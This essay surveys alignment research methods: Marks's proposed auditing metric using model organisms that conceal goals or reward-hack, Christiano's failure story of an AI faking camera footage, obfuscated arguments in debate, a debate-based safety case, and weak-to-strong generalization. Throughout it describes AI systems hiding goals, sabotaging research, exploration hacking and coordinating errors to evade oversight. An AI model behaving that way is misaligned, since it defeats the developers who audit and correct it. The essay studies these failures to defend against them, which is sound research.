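She also thought more people would make the work more productive, at least at first. The first researchers in an area have nobody to mentor them, few people to hire and no audience for their results, so this argument weakens as the field grows. In 2021 she believed experimental alignment work was near the stage where each newcomer still made the others more useful, though she warned this could change rapidly.

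Cotra also thought that experimental work made it easier for funders and colleagues to judge whether a paper was progress, and that junior researchers could get better mentoring as a result. Wentworth later blamed the same visibility of results for driving people away from hard problems. They may both be right, because visible results can help a funder find the better of two debate projects and still mislead the funder about whether to support debate or theory.

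### A score for alignment auditing

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks, who had worked on alignment auditing at Anthropic, extended the argument from feedback by proposing a score that a whole area of research could try to raise. An alignment auditor investigates an AI system for worrying behaviour, goals or tendencies, such as flattering its users or seeking reward in unintended ways. Auditing is part of the dispute about oversight because the system may be hiding what the auditor needs to find.

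He envied other areas of machine learning. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. People who work on efficiency try to make a system do more work per second. Someone could probably cheat on these measures, but in practice researchers seldom do, and they agree that better numbers usually mean progress. Alignment researchers have no such agreement. If someone stopped models from reward hacking (writing code that earns a good score without doing what the user wants) but left them as flattering as before, researchers would have to argue about whether this was real progress.

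Marks saw four drawbacks to having no measure of progress. The field is hard to expand, because newcomers do not know what to work on. Nobody can tell which lines of research are working, and he gave debate as an example of a method that people argue about because they cannot measure it. A few influential researchers set the direction for everyone else, although they have limited time, disagree with one another and may be wrong. Researchers cannot easily tell whether their own projects are going well until they publish and see how others react.

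His proposed measure is the success rate of an auditing agent, an AI system that carries out audits by itself. Researchers first train a model to have a known fault, which makes it a "model organism". They let the agent audit the model many times and count how often it finds the fault, then repeat the test after giving the agent an additional tool. If the agent succeeds more often, the tool has helped. Anthropic had already compared tools this way with three auditing agents.

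One possible use is model diffing, a group of techniques for finding how two models differ. Researchers usually test such a technique by applying it to some models and checking whether the results look right. Marks suggested giving the technique to an agent that has to discover that a model trained on insecure code has become badly behaved in general. He suggested the same kind of test for fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's internal activity to see whether the model reveals information it would normally suppress. Each team developing such methods had designed its own evaluation, so nobody could compare the results.

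Marks cautioned that, in August 2025, he knew of only one high-quality environment for open-ended audits. It contained a model that had learned to do whatever it believed the models scoring its answers would rate highly, and that concealed this goal when asked. The complicated training had made it stranger and less coherent than a normal model, and an auditor who found any one of certain training documents would immediately understand most of what was wrong. Marks estimated that building it had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

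With only one environment, his team had to develop and test the agents on the same model, which researchers normally try hard to avoid. Auditing is especially vulnerable to this problem because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. An auditor who already suspects that a model sabotages the training of its successor can confirm it fairly easily. A researcher who knows the answer may therefore accidentally give it away in the agent's instructions.

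Planted faults give researchers ground truth, so they can check whether the auditor finds every fault and whether every fault it reports is real. But Marks thought it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from models with planted faults, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on such faults. He suggested adding released models with known problems, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to reward hacking, or a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

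Compiling the answer key from faults that users have found would make the tests more realistic, but users found those faults because they were noticeable. The key would leave out the faults nobody has found, which are the hard case.

### Whether science can be scored

Richard Ngo replied under the post that a "numbers-go-up science" was a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science produces new concepts that cannot be compared numerically with the old ones. He thought alignment was a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers had pursued better numbers without developing deep explanations of how their systems think. Making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning would, he argued, steer people away from what the field most needs.

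Ngo argued that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Predicting exactly which puzzles in biology evolution would explain was about as hard as coming up with evolution. If someone had given physicists after Galileo a number to improve, they would have missed most of what followed, because nobody knew which numbers mattered. He regarded the drawbacks that Marks had listed as signs of a healthy young field. Newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on when the subject is confusing, and good researchers judge their own progress instead of waiting to see how people receive a paper. His main worry was that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

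Marks strongly agreed that bad metrics are worse than none. He said he was not asking people to invent metrics in general, and wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with this one. He also thought solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real. The physicists who built the atomic bomb proved they understood something by producing a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

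The bomb is a good example of testing an insight after someone has had it. It does not show that a target chosen in advance would have led anyone to nuclear physics, which was the point in dispute, so Ngo could accept the example without giving up his argument. Also, everyone could see the explosion, but oversight of the hard case offers no comparable demonstration.

Another commenter sided with Marks, arguing that alignment is closer to engineering than to science because its goal is to build AI systems with particular properties. They added that scientists can usually manage without a shared measure because others can easily check their predictions. When predictions are hard to check, people rely more on the judgement of a few experts, and a measure could reduce that reliance.

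Some researchers who liked the proposal had doubts about the test models. Ryan Greenblatt feared that they would be too different from the cases of misalignment that worried him most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can catch them by provoking them in various ways and watching what they do, but he did not expect this to work in those cases. Fabien Roger thought that for most combinations of method and planted fault, the success rate would be close to either 0% or 100%. He therefore cared less about raising a success rate from 50% to 60% than about building models on which every existing method fails, and then finding a method that clearly works. Marks agreed that building the models was the hard and important part, but said that researchers still needed automated agents to repeat the audits, because a person cannot redo an audit after learning the answer.

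### How good a measure has to be

A calculation can test the claim that a bad metric is worse than none. Suppose researchers have 100 oversight methods. Each has a true value V, which is how well it would work in the hard case, and a score M on some test. Both follow a normal distribution, expressed in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then:

V = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × E

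E is the part of the true value that is independent of the score. Picking the method with the highest score does not change E on average, so that method's expected true value is ρ times its expected score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation between score and true value | Expected true value of the top-scoring method |
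|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in true value. The top-scoring method is still expected to be 0.75 standard deviations above average, better than about 77% of all the methods, so even a rather poor measure is much better than choosing at random. At zero correlation, choosing the top scorer is no better than choosing at random, and below zero it is worse. The correlation could be negative if, for example, some methods make a model honest, others only teach it to hide its faults, and the models that hide their faults score higher.

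The calculation also supports Roger's emphasis on better test models, because a modest improvement in the test would raise the winner's expected value slightly more than testing ten times as many methods. With 100 methods and a correlation of 0.3, the expected value is 0.75. Testing 1,000 methods at the same correlation would raise it to 0.97, while keeping to 100 methods and raising the correlation to 0.4 would bring it to 1.00.

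However, researchers without a metric use their own judgement, as Ngo wants them to, rather than choosing at random. If that judgement had a correlation of 0.4 with true value, replacing it with a metric at 0.3 would lower the expected value of the chosen method from 1.00 to 0.75. Combining the two would instead raise it to about 1.19, if their errors were unrelated. Ngo's warning is therefore most convincing when a metric replaces judgement, which may easily happen with newcomers who have not yet developed much judgement.

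The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same however high the scores go. The summarisation project gives a reason to doubt this, because the predicted ratings were a good guide only until training optimised the model too hard for them. Choosing among 100 finished methods applies only mild optimisation pressure, but a field that spends years designing methods to do well on the same few tests applies much more.

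### Good scores and false confidence

So far the calculation covers only which method researchers choose. It leaves out what they believe about the method afterwards.

Suppose a developer can safely release a system only with an oversight method at least two standard deviations better than average. With 100 methods and a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality, the top scorer has about a 10% chance of being that good. The measure helps, since a method picked at random has a 2% chance. But the top method will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so a developer who takes the score at face value will believe the method is good enough and be wrong about nine times out of ten. Without a score, the same developer might have held the system back.

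The harm from one bad release could easily outweigh the benefit of choosing a somewhat better method. Developers can avoid that harm if they know the correlation and discount the score accordingly. But without an answer key for the hard case, they can only estimate the correlation by arguing from the similarities and differences between the test and the system they want to release.

One commenter on the auditing proposal said they would hesitate to call a new model aligned just because it passed the audit, even if the auditor had found the planted fault every time. A capable model might be working against its auditors, and would then exploit anything they had overlooked.

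Release decisions could well depend on these scores. Marks expected that good results would probably persuade his colleagues and researchers at other AI companies to use the tools to audit future models before deployment. People can usually confirm a fault that such an audit finds, because most of the difficulty is in thinking of it. But if the audit finds nothing, they need to know how often the auditor misses faults that arise naturally. Marks thought that how to test for this was the most important open question about building such environments.

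## The case for letting theory choose the experiments

Wentworth distrusts experiments on easy problems, while Cotra and Marks want the field to get more feedback from experiments. On a third view, researchers should keep running experiments but use theory to choose them. They would first work out how an oversight method could fail, then test it where they expect that failure. On this view, a high score is weak evidence about the hard case unless the test could have triggered the failure.

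### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's summarisation project, described this way of working in *My research methodology*. He thinks of an algorithm for training an AI system, then looks for a plausible story in which the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm or tries another. If he does not, he fills in more detail, because a vague proposal is harder to break. If the algorithm still survived once it was precise, he would build and test it. He also rejects any algorithm that would leave its developer unable to compete.

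The story does not have to be likely. Christiano treats it as plausible until somebody shows that it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world. This is a much stricter test than asking whether an algorithm usually works, but he thought it could speed up research. Thinking of one failure often takes less time than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He can also use simple, extreme examples, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. He does not have to predict what future AI systems will look like.

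### A camera feed that nobody can trust

Christiano's first example is a system that observes the world through cameras and predicts what they will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan it expects them to rate highest.

In his failure story, the system understands the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan to quietly gain influence and use that influence to feed the cameras convincing fake footage. It might leave security holes in some configuration files and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The fake footage can look better than anything that could really happen, so this plan gets the highest rating.

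An obvious fix is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed, as in debate. Christiano objects that the system may also predict events off camera, such as what code a distant computer is running, having learned to do so through a search too large for the assistants to break into pieces and check. Developers must use these predictions to avoid falling behind, but then they cannot tell whether the distant computer is about to falsify the footage.

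He next considered searching for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the videos. He imagined a counterexample in which a system predicts everything by simulating atoms and never connects them to anything people care about. He then realized this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But a system could still use concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to revising the algorithm.

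In all these stories, the system has information about the tampering that its developers lack. The stories therefore all lead to ELK, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on.

Suppose developers train a warehouse security system to report whether the goods are still there, using 10,000 cases in which they know the answer. The system could learn to answer from its own information about the goods or to report what a person watching the footage would believe. If the footage is accurate in all 10,000 cases, both strategies get a perfect score.

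The developers could stage some thefts with fake footage and label them correctly. This would expose a system that reports what the footage shows, but not one that reports what the developers would conclude, because they know about the tampering they staged. To tell this second system from an honest one, they need tampering that the people training the system do not know about. A separate team could stage it and withhold the answers from the trainers. More ordinary footage would not help distinguish the two, however well the system scored on it.

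### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Researchers working on debate found a similar problem through experiments. In the original 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and pursue one disputed part until a person can judge it. A dispute over a large piece of software might be narrowed to which version of a library is installed. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited abilities could settle very large problems this way, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

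In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. People played the debaters and judges in the experiments. The researchers found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to prevent this. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes each statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later without revealing what has been said since.

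They could not fix one problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of them wrong, so that neither debater can find the error.

A fast test can prove that the product of two enormous primes is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says that none contains a factor. One of these 1,000 claims is false. Both debaters know this, but to find the false claim they would have to factor the number, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. If the honest debater picks a range at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the claim about it is true.

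The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge has no clear way to tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to reject this trick, since factoring is obviously hard. They worried more about physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for that claim, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

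Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. If all 30 steps have to hold and their errors are independent, 99% confidence in each step gives 74% confidence in the conclusion, and 96% confidence in each gives only 29%.

Barnes and Christiano traced the difficulty to how experts know things. An expert may be justifiably confident because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI system could be in the same position. They described a key step in alignment as getting models to honestly tell people everything they know, which is very close to the aim of ELK. Wentworth's Bob, who chose debate because it gave him results, might have ended up at the problem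 Alice left.

### Making the prover find the error

The first theoretical fix was to abandon splitting and have the debater write out the whole argument. A programmer would then have to document why every piece of the code works, and debate would lose most of the efficiency that made it attractive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. In each round, she earns a reward if she correctly predicted how Bob's new estimates would conflict with his previous one. In the last round, human judgement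 replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. In the old game, Bob had to find it. Now he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point.

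This rule would also let a dishonest Bob cast doubt on good arguments, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

For example, suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. The majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are flawed. To overturn the conclusion, Bob has to give each of the 40 a 25% chance of being flawed, so ρ is 4 and an honest Alice can point to a large error. Now suppose the argument is a proof with 40 necessary steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 2.5% chance of being that step, which makes ρ 40. Alice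 can point only to a tiny error, even though Bob's verdict on the whole proof is completely wrong.

With an argument d levels deep, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results:

- If Alice answers correctly, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice is right on only a fraction c of questions, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can hold her average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

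With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0039. An Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus η, so training favours honesty if η is well below 0.0008. Instability makes the protocol reject some correct arguments, but the limit on a dishonest Alice still holds, so she cannot use instability to win with false ones. The paper suggests that software could check mathematical proofs, which are often unstable.

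One remaining difficulty is that the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With three subclaims the factor is 512, and with ten it is over a billion. Bob may need less computation than the bound allows, but to keep the theorem's bound low, Alice would have to divide the 60 drug studies into small groups.

The proof also builds Bob by a procedure nobody could run, because every step uses the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find one. When experimenters first trained language models on the whole protocol, using long multiple-choice problems with known answers, the protocol failed. They attributed the failure to a mismatch between the theorem's assumptions and how such training works, and did not think larger scale alone would fix it.

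An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors in its July 2026 revision.

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For experiments, she favoured using well-informed, well-trained human judges and requiring them to reach the correct answer very reliably. The lower standard of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, she said, pushed researchers towards large numbers of cheap, shallow examples.

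The theory can also guide how to set up an experiment. Most debate experiments have given both sides the same task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving them different ones, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. The theorem suggests a further test of whether honest provers do worse with unstable arguments than with stable ones of similar difficulty.

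### Listing the evidence that a safety argument needs

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote one for a system that does not exist yet, to find out what evidence its developer would need.

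They imagined an AI company using a somewhat superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger in this scenario is that the agent sabotages the research with false results.

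| Claim the developer must defend | Evidence the developer could offer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good players exist with realistic computing power; signs that further training brings little improvement | No reliable way to show that the agent is not holding back winning strategies |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers almost always | A proof about the protocol; trial debates on questions with known answers | Arguments may be unstable, and human judges may make systematic errors |
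| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training during deployment | Works only where a few errors do little harm |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent may coordinate its errors across runs |

The gap in the first row is called exploration hacking. A debater may avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, such as giving a good counterargument it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. They admit that treating it as the main threat to the first claim is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave blank the part where the developer would have to show that arguments are stable.

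The last row matters because errors add up across runs. An agent that makes errors in 1% of its actions averages ten errors in a run of 1,000 actions. If sabotage takes 30 errors, a single run looks safe. But 100 runs produce about 1,000 errors, and a scheming agent that could coordinate between runs might concentrate them in one run. The argument therefore requires each run to be isolated from the others.

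The list makes it easier to see which claim an experiment tests. Most earlier debate experiments used one set of reading-comprehension questions and simple, shallow debates. Better judge accuracy in such experiments would support part of the second claim but none of the other three. Buhl and colleagues ask for tests of whether stability fails in practice, whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted, and whether training settles where the theory predicts. They also want researchers to train models that deliberately practise exploration hacking, so that others can try to catch them.

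Bowkis and colleagues, including three of the same authors, applied similar reasoning to evidence with correlated errors, which they think existing protocols handle badly. They propose building tasks with complicated correlations and known answers, and comparing new and old protocols on them. Finished research that a model has not seen in training could also supply hard questions of judgement with known outcomes.

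*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from safety-critical industries but are moving away from how those industries use it. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it guides research years before deployment. But it works through only one of the three dangers it identifies, leaving malicious code and the agent's escape for later.

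Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hope such low-stakes systems could help with the alignment research needed for more dangerous systems, where the third and fourth claims would fail.

### What the history of debate offers each side

Defenders of experiments can point out that human debates made obfuscated arguments a practical concern. Irving and others had warned years earlier that an honest debater's best strategy might take too much computation, but a theorist might have dismissed that as a curiosity about factoring. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that this was hard to distinguish from honest play.

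The discovery also depended on the team examining the arguments step by step and changing the rules whenever someone found a way to cheat. If they had recorded only how often judges chose the right answer, they might have learned that dishonest debaters sometimes won, but not why.

Critics of streetlighting can reply that more debates of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem. Researchers needed a definition of stability to identify which arguments were in danger, and a proof that different rules could protect the rest. Experimenters who later trained models on the protocol also had the theory's assumptions to check when it failed.

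This is a single case, and it is easy to remember because theory and experiment informed each other. A fair comparison would also count theoretical programmes that never led to a useful experiment.

### Whether worst-case reasoning asks too much

Engineers do not usually require a design to survive every way someone can imagine it failing. Some commenters compared alignment to building bridges. Christiano saw no reason to expect that anyone could design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, but he thought deceptive AI was more like a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes because the owner opened a compressed file. Programmers should be able to rule that out by writing the software correctly, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be.

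People who find the software comparison convincing have reason to look for an algorithm with no failure story, while those who think alignment is more like bridge building will settle for methods that fail rarely and have backups. Christiano relied partly on intuition here and said it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looked as if it worked.

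His standard also rejects training on human feedback, which developers use widely and which has made their models more useful. He did not claim that this training fails today, and he thought the camera story might take a long time to come true. But a researcher who dropped every method with a failure story would have dropped this one and missed whatever people have learned from using it.

It is also unclear when a story about how a proposal might fail should count against it. In the comments, Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised a hard case for one of Christiano's earlier proposals long before he moved on from it. The proposal was to have AI assistants help people supervise, and the hard case was translating between two languages using people who each knew only one. Shah asked what had later made the objection convincing. Christiano answered that he had probably always had a story about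 how the proposal might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without many big changes. In practice, his method still relies on judgement about which failures a revision can fix.

The debate theorists did not hold to the strictest standard either. Their guarantee covers average performance over a range of questions, and their protocol does not handle unstable arguments. Worst-case reasoning helped them find the problem, but they then accepted a weaker guarantee with stated conditions. Someone who thinks the conditions are unrealistic can test them.

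The theory has had little practical effect so far. It has mainly produced protocols, proofs and lists of open problems, and developers cannot yet rely on a safety case built from them. Christiano expected something like this. He thought even a very good algorithm on paper would need far more applied than theoretical work, and that there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so he wanted both kinds of research to go on in parallel.

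Theory can also be slow. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, the new protocol appeared in 2025, and the corrected proof appeared in 2026. Over the same years, companies released several generations of more capable models. A developer who has to supervise the next generation may need an imperfect method before theorists have worked out where it fails.

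## Weak-to-strong supervision: what its measure captures and what it leaves out

Weak-to-strong supervision is a good test of the relevance claim because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), which introduced it, also lists the ways its experiment differs from the hard case. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI thought earlier research had either tackled the supervision of superhuman systems with theory and toy problems, or had studied people supervising present models and so avoided the main difficulty. They wanted an experiment that included the difficulty but still gave quick results.

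"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that a large language model might outperform the small model whose labels it is trained on, because pretraining has already given it most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The small model's labels would only have to bring that knowledge out.

### The experiment and its score

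The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. Researchers train a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered:

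PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student copies all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, and 1 if it does as well as the ceiling model.

Researchers need the correct answers to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so they cannot calculate PGR for the hard case. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. They also said they had checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, out of that process.

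PGR also leaves out which mistakes remain. In the example above, the student is still wrong on a quarter of the questions. Those mistakes might be harmless, or they might be on the questions where a developer most needs a reliable answer.

### Results on three kinds of task

The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer.

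| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What helped most | PGR with that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size | Higher, especially for large students |
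| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, and stopping at the best moment | About 30–40% |

The students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, which was surprising because the researchers had trained them only to imitate those teachers. But the results were weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to what developers do when they align a model.

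One of the two aids for reward modelling was to train the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which answers people preferred. The other was to stop training when the student's accuracy against the correct answers was highest. Burns and colleagues called this second aid cheating because it uses the correct answers. Nobody could use it in the hard case, and without it PGR would have been perhaps five percentage points lower.

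The confidence method mixes the teacher's label with the student's true-or-false prediction. For the largest students, that prediction eventually made up 75% of the training target. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards "true". The target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep predicting "true" even though the teacher's label favours "false".

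To turn the student's predictions into true-or-false answers, the team set a cut-off that counted exactly half of each batch as true. This suited their datasets, which they had roughly balanced between the two answers. They had seen confidence methods do badly on very unbalanced data, and a search for back doors in software would involve such data, since most programs have none. They suggested estimating the right proportion from the teacher's labels, but those labels will give a poor estimate if the teacher cannot recognise back doors.

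The chess result is relevant to the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. Each model in the chain taught a somewhat larger one, and the final student did better than when the smallest model taught it directly. In early tests, however, the same technique helped only a little with language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

### Students that cannot easily copy

Burns and colleagues named two main disanalogies. One is *imitation saliency*, meaning how readily a student can predict and copy its supervisor.

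Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answers a person would give. The student models in the OpenAI experiment had no comparable practice at predicting their teachers, which were small language models. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. With human supervisors, larger models might instead copy more mistakes, because a more capable model may be better at predicting people.

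The team tested an extreme version of this worry by adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. The drop shows that the good scores depended on copying being difficult. It does not predict what would happen with human supervisors, because their opinions would seldom appear in the question.

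Another of their tests compared teachers with equal accuracy but different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student could not learn to predict them and did much better than its teacher. When the student could reproduce the teacher's reasoning exactly, it hardly improved on the teacher. To predict how well this training would work with human supervisors, researchers would therefore need to know how predictable the supervisors' errors are, as well as how often they occur. People often make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

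### Knowledge that people had already written down

The other disanalogy is *pretraining leakage*. The student models were pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, which almost certainly included questions like those in the experiment. The weak labels may only have had to elicit a kind of answer that was already common in that writing. A superhuman model might have learned things that no person has written down, and nobody knows whether weak labels would elicit such knowledge as easily.

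Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this leakage. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach models that had been trained on images without category labels.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller-gap student (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger-gap student (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

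Both students clearly beat their teacher, so leakage cannot fully explain the effect. But the experiment used ordinary categories that people can check, and it left open whether weak labels can draw out knowledge beyond human understanding. In the table, the student with the lower PGR was also the more accurate classifier, because its ceiling was so much higher.

The team asked other researchers to fix both disanalogies and find new ones. They suggested checking whether results were similar with human teachers, such as third graders supervising the best available models, and running experiments on tasks where the model has to write something complicated. They also wanted to know whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still be reliable after another model had been trained extensively to score well on it, and whether anyone could estimate a student's errors without correct labels.

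An appendix lists assumptions that the wider plan depends on, including that pretrained models are not already deceptive. If that assumption were false, a student might answer well during an experiment and badly afterwards, and its PGR would be the same as that of a student that kept answering well.

### Why a strong student should eventually copy

Abram Demski (2025), in an essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, asked why the effect happens at all. One might expect a strong model to represent everything a weak model can, and so to learn to reproduce the weak model's labels exactly if given enough of them.

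Demski answered with an example about coins. The teacher thinks a coin will either always land heads or always land tails, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Asking the teacher about each toss separately produces a mixture of labels, such as heads, tails, tails, heads. The student knows both of the teacher's hypotheses and perhaps many others, but it may lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, which it would need to predict that mixture. A reader objected that the teacher never expects a mixed sequence, so the student should not have to imitate one. Demski had already said that generating every toss separately was a drastic simplification.

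Demski compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn to predict the typos, so they learn roughly what the corrected book would have taught. In a similar theoretical analysis that he cites, the student improves on its teacher when it cannot copy the teacher's mistakes without also going wrong on similar questions that the teacher got right.

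Both explanations depend on limits to what the student can represent. As the gap between student and teacher grows, these limits should disappear, and at some point the student will be able to learn the typos too. Demski added that copying would become easier if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by its teacher. He also thought the usual explanation implied that the student could do only about as well as the best performance in its pretraining data, which in many fields means the best human performance. To do better than that, the student would have to rely on whatever tendencies the network has apart from what it learned from people.

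His remedy was to treat the teacher's labels as weaker evidence than real data and to limit their total influence on the student. Suppose the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of answering correctly over copying the teacher, and each of the teacher's mistakes doubles the odds of copying. The odds are about even after 10 mistakes and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of copying after 20. Halving the weight of every label only delays these shifts to 20 and 40 mistakes.

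But if each mistake counts half as much as the one before, the strengths add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. Together, the teacher's mistakes can then multiply the odds of copying by at most 2², or 4, so the odds against copying never drop below 250 to 1.

The limit also restricts what the student learns from the teacher's correct labels, so a limit that is too tight will stop the student from learning the task. Somebody has to decide how much to trust the teacher's labels, and in the hard case they cannot check that decision against the truth. Demski admitted that he wrote the formal part in a hurry and did not define the size of an update. He also said his proposal offered no more hope of reaching superhuman performance or handling unfamiliar situations than the original method did.

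### Replications and other explanations

EleutherAI, a group that studies open-source language models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model as the student. The student beat its teacher on 21 of 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was nearly perfect. The basic result therefore also holds for models other than OpenAI's.

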